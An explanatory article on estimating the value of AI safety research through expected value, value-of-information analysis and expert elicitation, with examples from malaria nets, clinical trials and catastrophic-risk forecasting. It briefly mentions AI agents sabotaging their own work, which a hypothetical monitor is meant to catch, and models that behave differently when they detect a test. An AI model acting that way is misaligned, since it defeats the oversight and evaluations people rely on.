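# Estimating the impact of AI safety research with value-of-information analysis and expert elicitation

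## What does it mean to estimate the return on AI safety research?

AI safety research is technical work that aims to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause serious harm. Estimating its return means quantifying how much harm a given project prevents for the money and researcher time it uses. Foundations, governments and AI companies fund these projects and have to choose among them. Estimating the return is hard because the most important result would be a catastrophe that does not happen, which nobody can observe. Two methods are meant to address this problem. Structured expert elicitation uses a fixed procedure to turn specialists' judgement into probabilities, and value-of-information analysis calculates how much it is worth to learn something before making a decision.

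*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the research into four areas: assessing risks, building systems that behave as specified, controlling systems once they are running, and preparing society for the failures that still happen. In an "uplift study", for example, researchers measure how much more a would-be attacker can do with a model than without it. Interpretability researchers look inside a model for the computations that produce its answers. Others build monitors that watch an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) and interrupt it when it does something dangerous.

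The harms in question range from fraud to the end of human control over AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups them into malicious use (such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons), malfunctions, and wider disruption (for instance to labour markets). *Our priority research areas*, a call for proposals from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is narrower and seeks research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

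### One grant, in numbers

Funders of AI safety research have to choose between good projects. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder on course to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, writes in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones". Its recent grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), and $68 million for Epoch AI, which publishes data on the progress of AI. A better training method and a better dataset have no natural unit in common, so the funder has to compare them by how much each would reduce the probability of serious harm, which is the aim of both.

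Suppose a team asks a funder for $2 million to build a monitor that catches AI agents sabotaging their own work. The funder is worried about a particular disaster that would kill 100 million people. It estimates a 20% chance that the team will produce a working monitor and, if the monitor works, a 25% chance that leading AI developers will install it. The funder thinks installing it would reduce the probability of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points.

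Changes this small are easier to handle in basis points. A basis point of risk is 0.01 percentage points of probability, so the installed monitor removes ten of them. Using basis points also prevents a common confusion between absolute and relative changes. "Cuts the risk by 10%" could mean that a 50% risk falls to 40% or to 45%, but a cut of 1,000 basis points can only mean that it falls to 40%.

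The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. This grant has a 5% chance (20% of 25%) of removing ten basis points and a 95% chance of removing none, so its expected value is half a basis point. The funder may be right to make the grant even though it will most likely achieve nothing.

But half a basis point overstates the grant's impact, because someone else might have built the same monitor. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a project and what would have happened without it. Some groups that advise donors report all the "money moved" as their own achievement. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, points out that the advice caused none of the giving if the donor would have given the same sum to an equally good charity anyway. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 60% chance that another team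 would produce an equivalent monitor in time. The grant's expected reduction is then 0.2 basis points, 40% of the original 0.5, and the cost is $10 million per basis point.

The team then asks for a second $2 million. Because the first $2 million already covers its best ideas, the extra money raises the chance of a working monitor only from 20% to 26%. The full $4 million reduces risk at an average of about $15 million per basis point, but the second $2 million buys a reduction of only 0.06 basis points, at roughly $33 million per basis point. The marginal return is the good done by the next dollar, rather than by the average dollar. If another project would remove 0.1 basis points for $2 million, or $20 million per basis point, the funder should give the second $2 million to that project, even though the monitor team has the better average.

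### From a grant to a lower risk

The example rests on a chain of five links, and the further along the chain one goes, the less anyone can see.

| Link | In the example | Can anyone observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grant to researcher time | $2 million pays four people for two years | Yes, in budgets and payrolls |
| Researcher time to finding | 20% chance of a monitor that works | Mostly, in papers, code and replications |
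| Finding to adoption | 25% chance that developers install it | In part, where companies disclose what they use |
| Adoption to lower risk | Ten basis points off the disaster | No |
| Lower risk to value | 10,000 expected deaths averted per basis point | No; it depends on a judgement about what is at stake |

Findings are the easiest part to count. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 2,182 on AI safety. Of these, 35% were on interpretability, 19% on red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), and 18% on training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers dealt with control, deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. The count excludes work published elsewhere, which may be a lot because, according to Silva, the field developed mainly outside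 universities. It also gives every paper equal weight, whether or not the paper changes how companies train their models.

Adoption is harder to trace, even for the people who did the work. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, the standard tests that score how a model behaves in risky situations. The developers often did not know whether anyone used their benchmarks. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but still could not tell whether any model developer used it. The interviewees who worked in industry relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback for their own safety evaluations rather than published benchmarks. Five interviews cannot establish how common this is, but a funder may not be able to learn a benchmark's impact by asking the people who developed it.

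A research finding protects people only if someone uses it. Casper and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to adopt them.

It is easier to see whether companies have adopted safety measures on paper than whether those measures work. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced models in 2025, as Bengio and colleagues report. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, analysed 20 organisations that took part in an international reporting scheme on AI. Few disclosed their full methods or checked systematically whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Test scores do not establish conclusively that the measures work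 either, since models increasingly distinguish a test from real use.

There is also a statistical obstacle behind these practical ones. Suppose the monitor would lower the probability of the disaster from 5.0% to 4.9%. The most likely outcome is no disaster, with or without the monitor. By the usual standards for a randomised trial, detecting a difference that small would take about 700,000 worlds with the monitor and as many without it, but the funder has only one world to observe.

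### What a bed-net charity can measure

Charities that hand out insecticide-treated bed nets against malaria do have something like many worlds to compare, because they serve millions of children, some of whom get nets earlier than others. GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, bases its estimates for nets mainly on a combined analysis of 23 randomised trials. *Essential interventions for child health* summarises an earlier review of trials, which found that nets save about 5.5 lives a year per 1,000 children protected (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 7.7). *African Malaria Control Programs Deliver ITNs* (Eisele and Steketee, 2011) discusses household surveys from several countries that also linked wider net ownership to substantially lower child mortality.

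In August 2026 GiveWell announced its largest grant so far, for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* estimates 92 million nets, 46 million of which would not otherwise reach anyone, and about 67,000 deaths averted. Dividing the $276 million by the deaths averted gives roughly $4,100 per death, within the range of $3,000 to $8,000 in GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)*.

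The figure of 67,000 averted deaths comes from a model, as an estimate for an AI grant would, and nobody will ever confirm it by counting. Some of the model's inputs are also uncertain. GiveWell attributes 56% of certain child deaths in the country to malaria, while a tissue-sampling study in Sierra Leone, a broadly similar setting, found malaria to be a cause in 43%. But researchers can check the model against evidence from the field. GiveWell's staff, for example, compared child deaths in nearby households on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had recently received nets.

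The hypothetical monitor looks more cost-effective than the nets. With an expected risk reduction of 0.2 basis points, it averts 2,000 deaths in expectation, at $1,000 each. But if installing the monitor removes one basis point of risk rather than ten, the cost rises to $10,000 per death averted, and the nets are more cost-effective. The funder could not learn from a survey or trial which figure is right. Coefficient Giving (2026) faces this choice in practice, since it paid $212 million of the net grant and also funds AI safety on a large scale.

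### Ranges in place of single numbers

A funder who estimates the team's chance of success at 20% knows that it might be 5% or 35%. The funder can express this uncertainty as a probability distribution, which gives the values a quantity could take and how likely each one is. In the simplest kind, a uniform distribution, every value between two limits is equally likely.

Multiplying several distributions by hand is awkward, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value at random from each distribution, runs the calculation, stores the answer and repeats this many thousands of times. The stored answers show how far the result could vary.

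In the monitor example, suppose the chance of success lies anywhere from 0 to 40%, the chance of adoption from 0 to 50%, the effect from 0 to 20 basis points, and the chance that nobody else would have built the monitor from 0 to 80%. The midpoints of these ranges are the original numbers, and if a computer draws each value independently, the average result is still 0.2 basis points. But half of the runs come out below 0.08, and the best tenth of runs, in which all four values tend to be high, supply nearly half of the total benefit.

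In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones used this kind of simulation to estimate how much of its income a society should spend on lowering the risk of extinction from AI. Jones drew the risk from a flat range of 0 to 2%, and drew four other inputs, including the share of the risk that spending could remove, from flat ranges of their own. Over 10 million runs, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, which Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, attributes to the risk being negligible or the spending ineffective. Running the simulation so many times makes the average precise, but the average still depends on the ranges Jones chose. When Jones let the risk go up to 10%, it rose to 20.7%.

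The inputs can also be correlated. A project abstract on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, proposes a model of the marginal return on AI safety work. In the model, direct safety work has the higher return if human-level AI arrives soon, while theory and field-building have the higher return if it arrives late. The arrival date therefore affects several parts of the calculation at once. The abstract calls for a joint probability distribution, which gives the likelihood of each combination of values, with expert judgement as one of its sources.

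### Where the two methods come in

Every number in the monitor example depends at least partly on someone's judgement. Structured expert elicitation is a way to collect such judgements with less distortion. An analyst puts the same precisely worded questions to several specialists, asks for probabilities or ranges, and combines the answers by a rule. The answers also show how much the specialists disagree, which a single grantmaker's hunch cannot. Experts can avoid basis points by comparing projects directly, for example by judging one to be three times as valuable as another. Analysts can later check some of these judgements, such as the probability that developers will install a monitor by a certain date, but they can't observe how many basis points the monitor removed.

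Value-of-information analysis starts from such probabilities and helps the funder decide whether to find out more before it commits. Before paying for the monitor, it could spend $50,000 on asking AI developers what would make them install one. If it would make the same grant whatever they answered, the inquiry has no value for this decision. GiveWell's research on nets had value in this sense because it led to a larger grant, which included provinces closer to the funding threshold, and to more frequent distribution in some areas. In AI, waiting for evidence can also be harmful. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, and waiting can leave society exposed. Value-of-information analysis weighs the expected gain from a better decision against the cost of getting the evidence, and it can show which uncertain number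 to study first.

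## How is the value of information calculated?

The value of information (VOI) is the expected value of learning first and then choosing, minus the expected value of choosing now. It is zero if nothing the decision-maker could learn would change the choice.

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked this out in detail for business problems such as how large a sample to take before acting. They complained that in most statistical practice people treated thresholds like .05 with "superstitious awe" and gave only nominal attention to the consequences of a decision. In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard published *Information Value Theory*, a short paper on how to put a price on reducing uncertainty (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). Health economists took up the method to plan clinical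 trials, and forecasters have adapted it to catastrophic risk.

### The value of knowing everything

Suppose a funder can support one of two research agendas. Agenda A continues existing work and yields 8 units of good for certain. Agenda B tests a new idea and yields 30 units with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. (A unit could be, for example, a hundredth of a basis point of risk.) B's expected yield is 6 units, so a funder who has to choose now picks A and gets 8.

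Now suppose the funder could find out for certain, before choosing, whether B will work. There is a 20% chance that the answer is yes, in which case it takes B and gets 30. Otherwise it takes A and gets 8. Its expected yield is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 8 = 12.4, which is 4.4 more than it gets by choosing blind. This gain is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI:

EVPI = E[max over d of U(d, θ)] − max over d of E[U(d, θ)]

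Here d is the decision, θ (theta) is the unknown state of the world, U is the value of making that decision in that state, and E is the average over the possible values of θ. The term to the left of the minus sign is the average value if the funder learns θ before picking the best option, and the term to the right is the average value if it has to pick one option for all the states.

The figure of 4.4 can also be calculated as an expected loss. Picking A is a mistake only if B would have worked. There is a 20% chance of that, and the funder would lose 22 units, so the expected loss is 4.4. Raiffa and Schlaifer showed that the two calculations always agree. They recommended starting with this number because it is fairly easy to compute and no study can be worth more. The funder can therefore refuse a study that costs the equivalent of 5 units, whatever its design.

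EVPI depends on whether information could change the funder's choice, not just on how uncertain the funder is. If A yielded 31 units for certain, the funder would be just as unsure about B, but the EVPI would be zero because the funder would choose A whatever it learned about B. EVPI also covers only the options and uncertainties written down in the analysis. Raiffa and Schlaifer acknowledged this, describing the first step of any analysis as a "purely intuitive selection" of the options worth considering. If studying B would have led the funder to some agenda C that nobody had thought of, the EVPI of 4.4 does not include that benefit.

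### The value of knowing one thing

The funder can't get perfect information about everything, but it may be able to settle a single question. Suppose B works only if its method succeeds (probability 0.4) and AI developers then adopt it (probability 0.5). If these are independent, the chance of both is still 0.2.

Suppose the funder can learn only whether the method will succeed. If it will, B's expected yield rises to 15 and the funder switches to B. If not, the funder stays with A. The funder's expected yield is then 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 8 = 10.8, so the information is worth 10.8 − 8 = 2.8 units. Learning only whether developers would adopt the method is worth less. If they would, B's expected yield rises to 12 and the funder still switches. The funder's expected yield is then 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 8 = 10, a gain of 2 units. If the two questions cost the same to investigate, the funder should start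 with whether the method will succeed.

These gains are the expected values of partial perfect information, or EVPPI. Writing φ (phi) for the quantity that the funder learns exactly:

EVPPI(φ) = E over φ of [max over d of E(U(d, θ) given φ)] − max over d of E[U(d, θ)]

Some uncertain quantities have an EVPPI of zero. For example, if A's yield were equally likely to be 7 or 9, the funder would choose A either way, because B is worth only 6, so it should pay nothing to find out A's yield. According to *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating*, EVPPI tends to be large when the quantity is very uncertain, it strongly influences the result, and the decision is in doubt.

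EVPPIs do not add up to the EVPI. In the example, they sum to 4.8, more than the EVPI of 4.4, because a "no" to either question is enough for the funder to avoid B. The sum can also be less than the EVPI, as in Howard's example, given here with dollar amounts added. A company is bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost it (anything from 0 to $1 million, all equally likely) or what the lowest rival bid will be (anything from 0 to $2 million, all equally likely). Without more information, its best bid is $1.25 million, with an expected profit of about $281,000. Learning its own cost would be worth only about $10,000, and learning the lowest rival bid would be worth $281,000. Learning both would be worth $302,000, about $10,000 more than the two separate values combined.

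In Howard's example, learning the lowest competing bid was worth 27 times as much as learning the company's own costs. A manager might well have started with the costs because they are easier to investigate, and so have spent money on the less valuable question.

### The value of an imperfect study

Most real studies can give wrong answers. Suppose the funder can pay for a pilot of agenda B. The pilot comes out positive in 80% of cases where B works and in 10% of cases where it does not.

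A positive result has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. The probability that B works and the result is positive is 0.16, so a positive result raises the probability that B works from 20% to 0.16 / 0.24, or about 67%. B's expected yield rises to 20, and the funder switches from A to B. If the result is negative, which has a probability of 0.76, B has only about a 5% chance of working and the funder keeps A.

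The table lists each agenda's contribution to the funder's expected yield under each result. This contribution is the probability of the result multiplied by the agenda's expected yield given that result.

| Result of the pilot | Agenda A | Agenda B | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (24%) | 1.92 | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| Negative (76%) | 6.08 | 1.20 | 6.08 |
| Total | 8.00 | 6.00 | 10.88 |

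With the pilot, the funder can expect 10.88 units instead of 8. The gain of 2.88 is the expected value of sample information, or EVSI. Its formula has the same form as the one for EVPPI, with the study's possible results y in place of the exact quantity φ:

EVSI(y) = E over y of [max over d of E(U(d, θ) given y)] − max over d of E[U(d, θ)]

The analyst does all this before anyone runs the study, by asking what the funder would do after each possible result. Raiffa and Schlaifer named this step "preposterior analysis". They then subtracted the cost of the study to get its expected net gain. If the pilot takes money and staff that would otherwise have produced 1 unit, its expected net gain is 1.88 units and the funder should run it.

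A less accurate pilot might come out positive in 55% of cases where B works and 45% of cases where it does not. A positive result would raise B's chance of working from 20% to 23%, and a negative result would lower it to 17%. But B needs at least a 26.7% chance of working (8 divided by 30) to be as good as A, so the funder would choose A whatever the pilot found. The pilot's EVSI is therefore exactly zero, even though either result would change what the funder believes about B.

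A study that has no value on its own can have value as part of a series. If the funder ran two of these weak pilots independently and both came out positive, the probability that B works would reach 27.2%, just above the threshold. The pair has a very small EVSI of 0.035 units, but an analyst who evaluated the pilots one at a time would have valued the pair at zero.

### Why free information cannot hurt, in expectation

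None of the values so far is negative. Free information can't have negative value for a single decision-maker who maximises expected utility.

In a three-page note in 1967, the British statistician I. J. Good proved that a person who looks at free evidence before choosing can expect to do at least as well as one who doesn't. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone betting on a horse can work out its chance of winning from the jockey's name alone, or from everything known about the race. On one view of probability, both answers are correct relative to their own evidence, so Ayer asked why anyone should prefer the one based on more evidence. Torsell finds a close forerunner of Good's proof in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in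 an unpublished note in the 1920s.

The pilot table contains the whole proof. Without the pilot, the funder has to pick one column and take its total, so the best it can get is 8. With the pilot, it can pick the better entry in each row and add those up. A sum of row-by-row maxima can never be smaller than the largest column total, because in every row the funder could have picked the entry from that column anyway. The two are equal only if a single column is at least as good as the others in every row, which is the case with the weak pilot. In symbols, where f(j, k) is the entry for option j and result k:

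sum over k of [max over j of f(j, k)] ≥ max over j of [sum over k of f(j, k)]

The guarantee applies to the average. In Howard's bidding example, knowing its own cost would raise the company's profit on average, but would lower it in 22% of cases and make no difference in 59%. For instance, a company that learns its costs are low will bid lower, and will sometimes earn less on a contract it would have won at the higher price.

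The theorem also depends on several assumptions:

- Looking costs nothing. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, point out that this rules out costs in time and missed opportunities as well as money.
- Looking does not change the thing observed or the options available afterwards. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure.
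- The decision-maker expects to update correctly on the evidence and then to choose the best option. Somebody who expects to misread the results, or to panic, may have good reason not to look.
- The state of the world does not depend on the choice. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that this fails in strategic settings, where extra information can lower expected utility. Skyrms shows that the theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, in which people treat their own choices as evidence about the world.
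- The decision-maker has a single, precise probability for each possibility. With ranges of probabilities the theorem can fail, as *Can free evidence be bad?* shows.

Ahmed and Salow add a stranger exception. A clock has no markings and one hand, which points in one of 60 directions. A person who glances at it can rule out every position except the true one and its two neighbours. The person can bet that the position is an odd number, or that it is even. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Before looking, neither is worth buying, because each has a 50% chance of winning. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so "even" now seems 67% likely, and the person buys that bet and loses. The glance leads to a losing bet wherever the hand points, so a person who understands the set-up should refuse to look.

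One objection is that anyone who knew which three positions were left could work out that the hand was on the middle one. Ahmed and Salow reply that people cannot always tell exactly what their evidence is. Philosophers dispute this claim, but the dispute matters little for a funder whose pilot ends in a written report. The assumptions about cost and side effects matter more. For example, a research team that knows its next grant depends on a pilot may design its work to pass the pilot.

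### When one study is better than another

A funder choosing between studies can use EVSI to rank them for a particular decision, but sometimes one study is at least as valuable as another for every decision. The statistician David Blackwell showed in 1951 that this is true for all expected-utility maximisers if and only if somebody could reproduce the second study's results by adding random noise to the first's.

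The strong pilot (80% and 10%) and the weak one (55% and 45%) satisfy this condition. Suppose someone uses a random number generator to report "positive" about 58% of the time when the strong pilot's result was positive, and about 44% of the time when it was negative. The reports are then positive in 55% of cases where B works and 45% of cases where it does not, just like the weak pilot's results. Anyone who has the strong pilot can therefore simulate the weak one, so nobody could gain by swapping the strong pilot for the weak one.

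Most pairs of studies cannot be ranked like this, because which one is more informative depends on the decision. For example, a lenient pilot might come out positive every time B works, but also 40% of the time when it does not. For the funder choosing between A and B, this pilot has an EVSI of 1.84, so the strong pilot, at 2.88, is better. If A yielded only 1 unit, however, the funder would choose B without a pilot. The strong pilot would then be worthless, because B would still have an expected yield of 1.6 after a negative result. The lenient pilot would be worth 0.48 units, because a negative result would prove that B will fail.

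### How health economists decide whether to run a trial

Health economists compare treatments that differ in both cost and effect, so they first express both in money. They usually measure the effect in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health. The net benefit of a treatment is E × λ − C, where E is its effect, C is its cost, and λ (lambda) is the most the health system will pay for a QALY. A treatment that adds 0.1 QALYs and costs £1,500 has a net benefit of £500 if λ is £20,000, and £1,500 if λ is £30,000.

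The health system should then choose the treatment with the highest average net benefit. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* argues that statistical significance should not affect this choice. Patients will get one treatment or the other in any case, so the one that looks better on average is the better choice even if the difference could be due to chance. How likely it is that the difference is due to chance matters for a separate decision about whether to pay for more evidence.

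To make that second decision, analysts run a Monte Carlo simulation of the treatments' costs and effects. EVPI is easy to calculate from the results. They take the net benefit of the best option in each run, average these figures, and subtract the highest average net benefit of any single option. *Value of Information Analysis Applied to the Economic Evaluation of Interventions* used this procedure on programmes to reduce juvenile delinquency, with 10,000 runs and a value of €71,700 for each year free of criminal activity. The Course House programme had the highest average net benefit, at €641,200 per adolescent, but another programme did better in some runs. The EVPI was €46,000 per adolescent.

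A trial's findings apply to everyone who will face the same choice, so the value per person is multiplied by the number of people affected. With 3,820 eligible adolescents, the total is €176 million. In medicine the analyst also has to judge how long the finding will stay useful. *Image-guided navigation for locally advanced primary and locally recurrent rectal cancer* counts 1,634 new Dutch patients a year for ten years and discounts later years at 4%, which is equivalent to 13,000 to 14,000 patients today. A five-year horizon would cut that by nearly half. When a population is very large, even a tiny value per patient can justify an expensive trial. In *Does directly administered antiretroviral therapy represent good value for money*, a study of HIV treatment in sub-Saharan Africa, the effective population is 1.6 million, so every dollar of EVPI per patient would justify spending up to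 $1.6 million on research.

If the population's EVPI is smaller than the cost of any useful trial, the analysis can stop. If it is larger, EVPPI helps to decide what to study. *Prioritisation and design of clinical trials* gives the example of choosing between a cohort study, which would follow a group of people over time to show how common a disease is, and a randomised trial, which would show how well a treatment works. The better choice depends partly on which uncertainty affects the decision more.

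EVPPI takes much more computing than EVPI because, in principle, the computer has to fix one input at some value, simulate everything else thousands of times, and then start again with the next value. *Value of Information* (Jackson, Presanis and colleagues, 2019) describes and extends a shortcut in which the analyst runs the simulation once, fits a curve that predicts each option's result from the input in question, and reads the averages off the curve. Shortcuts of this kind have made it practical to evaluate many possible trials at once. *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* compared 24 designs for a trial of an online weight-maintenance programme, simulating 3,000 outcomes for each.

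The last step is to scale the EVSI of a proposed trial up to the population and subtract the trial's cost. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence* also accounts for the harm from delay, since patients may go without the better option until the results arrive. If the remainder is negative, the trial is not worth running. If it is positive for several trial sizes, the best size is the one with the largest remainder.

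*Pharmacist-led management of chronic pain in primary care* used value of information to calculate how large a full trial should be. It followed a small pilot trial in which pharmacists either prescribed for patients with chronic pain or reviewed their medication, with both compared to usual treatment. A trial's cost rises steadily with each extra patient, but beyond a certain size each patient adds less information than the one before. At £20,000 per QALY, the best trial of pharmacist prescribing would have 780 patients in each arm, and the best trial of pharmacist review would have 540.

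When the amount the health system was willing to pay rose to £30,000 per QALY, the best trial sizes fell to 690 and 460. A likely explanation is that one option is a clearer winner from the start at the higher figure, so a trial would resolve less uncertainty about which to choose.

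## Which uncertainties about catastrophic risk are worth resolving?

Health economists can put a monetary value on a clinical trial because they already have one for a year of healthy life. There is no agreed value for avoiding a global catastrophe, an event that could severely damage or end civilisation. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), cites published estimates that range from $10 billion to infinity. If an analyst multiplies a small probability by such an uncertain value, the result depends mostly on which estimate they use.

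Researchers have adapted value of information to this problem in two ways. Barrett compares protective measures by how much risk they remove per dollar, without putting a value on the catastrophe, and uses this to calculate the most a funder should pay for research. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) calculates how much the answer to a question would change a forecaster's probability of catastrophe, without considering the catastrophe's value or any decision the answer might affect. Both call the result "value of information", but a question can score high on one measure and zero on the other.

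### Paying for research at a fixed rate per unit of risk

Suppose the best measure a funder knows of costs $10 million and removes 2 basis points of risk, which is $5 million per basis point. After some research, the funder instead chooses a measure that costs $12 million and removes 3 basis points. At the old rate, 3 basis points would have cost $15 million. The funder could therefore have spent up to $3 million on the research and still paid no more than $5 million per basis point.

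Barrett's formula generalises this. Let p0 be the annual probability of catastrophe if nobody does anything new, ps the probability with the most cost-effective measure in place, and c the cost of that measure. The letters b and a stand for before and after the research, and w is the most the funder should pay for it. At that price, the funder gets the same risk reduction per dollar with the research as without it:

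(p0_b − ps_b) / c_b = (p0_a − ps_a) / (c_a + w)

Solving for w gives:

w = c_b × (p0_a − ps_a) / (p0_b − ps_b) − c_a

In the example, this is 10 × 3/2 − 12 = 3. The funder does not know beforehand what the research will find, so Barrett averages over the possibilities:

E[c_b × (p0_a − ps_a) / (p0_b − ps_b) − c_a]

The harm from a catastrophe would appear on both sides of the first equation and cancel out. If the research removes all uncertainty, the result is an upper limit in dollars, like an ordinary EVPI.

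### Asteroids, comets and nuclear war

Barrett illustrates the formula with three threats. Asteroids more than a kilometre across hit the Earth about once in 300,000 years. Astronomers have found about 85% of the visible ones, and none of those is likely to hit in the next century, so Barrett puts the remaining risk at 15% of the total, or about 1 in 2 million per year. Dark comets called Damocloids are much harder to see, and their impact rate could be anywhere from zero to four per 300,000 years. Both impact rates are also uncertain by about a factor of two. For catastrophic nuclear war, Barrett uses a range from zero to 1 in 1,000 per year, with 1 in 10,000 as the most likely value.

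One protective measure, tracking and deflecting asteroids, costs $7.5 billion over 30 years and removes between 10% and 90% of the risk from visible asteroids, but does not reduce the risk from comets or war. The other, stockpiling a year's food for 7 billion people at $0.70 per person per day, costs $1.8 trillion. It removes between 10% and 90% of each of the three risks, because people could live on the stockpile if harvests failed. Barrett ran 10,000 simulations, with and without nuclear war in the model.

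| | Asteroids and comets only | With nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Annual risk removed per $1 billion: asteroid tracking | 40 in a billion | 40 in a billion |
| Annual risk removed per $1 billion: food stockpile | 2 in a billion | 100 in a billion |
| More cost-effective on average | Tracking | Stockpile |
| Chance that this measure really is better | 99.9% | 80% |
| Value of perfect information | $400 million | $2 billion |

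The best choice changes from tracking to food when the model includes nuclear war. An analyst who considered only objects from space would be 99.9% sure that tracking was best, and more astronomical research would not correct the mistake. Barrett therefore recommends assessing catastrophic risks together, starting with a broad, shallow model of all of them and then using value of information to decide where to add detail.

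The dollar figures are less reliable than the flip. In a simulation run where the same measure is best before and after the research, the formula gives c_b − c_b, or zero, so the whole $400 million comes from about ten runs out of 10,000, each worth some $400 billion. Barrett's derivation also treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages. With nuclear war in the model, dividing the averages would give well over $100 billion instead of $2 billion, because in a fifth of the runs the research would keep the funder from buying a $1.8 trillion stockpile that was not the best option.

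Barrett acknowledges several simplifications. The model treats an event as either a global catastrophe or not, and all catastrophes as equally bad. It assumes that the threats are independent and that their probabilities stay constant over time. The funder has no budget limit, which matters a lot when one of the options costs $1.8 trillion. Barrett also ignores the cost of the research and assumes that it would provide perfect information. Finally, the model has a single funder, whereas in reality many governments, charities and companies make these decisions separately, and each has other goals.

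Barrett could start from data from craters and telescope surveys. No comparable record exists for extinction caused by AI, so FRI's researchers asked people what would change their minds about the risk.

### How much would an answer tell a forecaster?

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for events in the coming decades that would be good indicators of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions. In each one-hour interview, the interviewee estimated the probability of extinction, then named an event that was at least 10% likely to happen by about 2030 and would change that estimate a lot. Interviewees did the same for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram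 in which each event is a fork and each path ends in a revised probability of extinction.

Many of the ideas were too vague to forecast. One expert imagined a "warning shot" in which AI systems exclude large numbers of people from some important part of life. FRI's team turned this into a question with explicit thresholds. For example, the answer is yes if by 2030 AI systems in some country have prevented at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The team wrote 75 questions in all. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, then about 20 minutes on each of a small selection.

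Each forecaster estimated P(U), the probability of extinction; P(c), the probability of the event in the question; and P(U|c), the probability of extinction if that event happens. The probability of extinction if c does not happen follows from these three, because P(U) is the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by the probabilities that c does and does not happen.

McCaslin and colleagues measure the change in belief with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If someone's probability of a yes-or-no event moves from p to q, the divergence in bits is:

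KL(q, p) = q × log2(q/p) + (1 − q) × log2((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The VOI of a question is the divergence the forecaster expects from learning the answer:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

Suppose a forecaster puts P(U), the probability of extinction, at 10% and P(c) at 20%. If c happens, P(U) rises to 30%, and if it doesn't, P(U) falls to 5%. The first change is 0.222 bits and the second is 0.024 bits, so the VOI is 0.2 × 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.024 = 0.0636 bits.

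That number is hard to interpret, and it depends on how sure the forecaster was to begin with. A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million has very little left to learn about it. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide the VOI by its maximum, which is the value of knowing for certain whether extinction will happen. For a forecaster at 10%, the maximum is −0.1 × log2(0.1) − 0.9 × log2(0.9) = 0.469 bits. Dividing 0.0636 by 0.469 gives a percentage of maximum value of information (POM VOI) of about 13.6%.

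A question about a dramatic event can still have a low score. If c in this example were 1% likely but still raised the risk to 30%, the POM VOI would be only about 0.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a page of data and code, includes an example with a score of zero. A forecaster called Eve puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% and would not change that estimate after a cyberattack that killed or injured a hundred people.

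### What the superforecasters found informative

McCaslin and colleagues compared the questions from the interviews with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. The highest-scoring interview question, with an average POM VOI of 6.34%, was whether AI systems will unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050, followed by a response that experts judge ineffective. The highest-scoring platform question, at 0.28%, was whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

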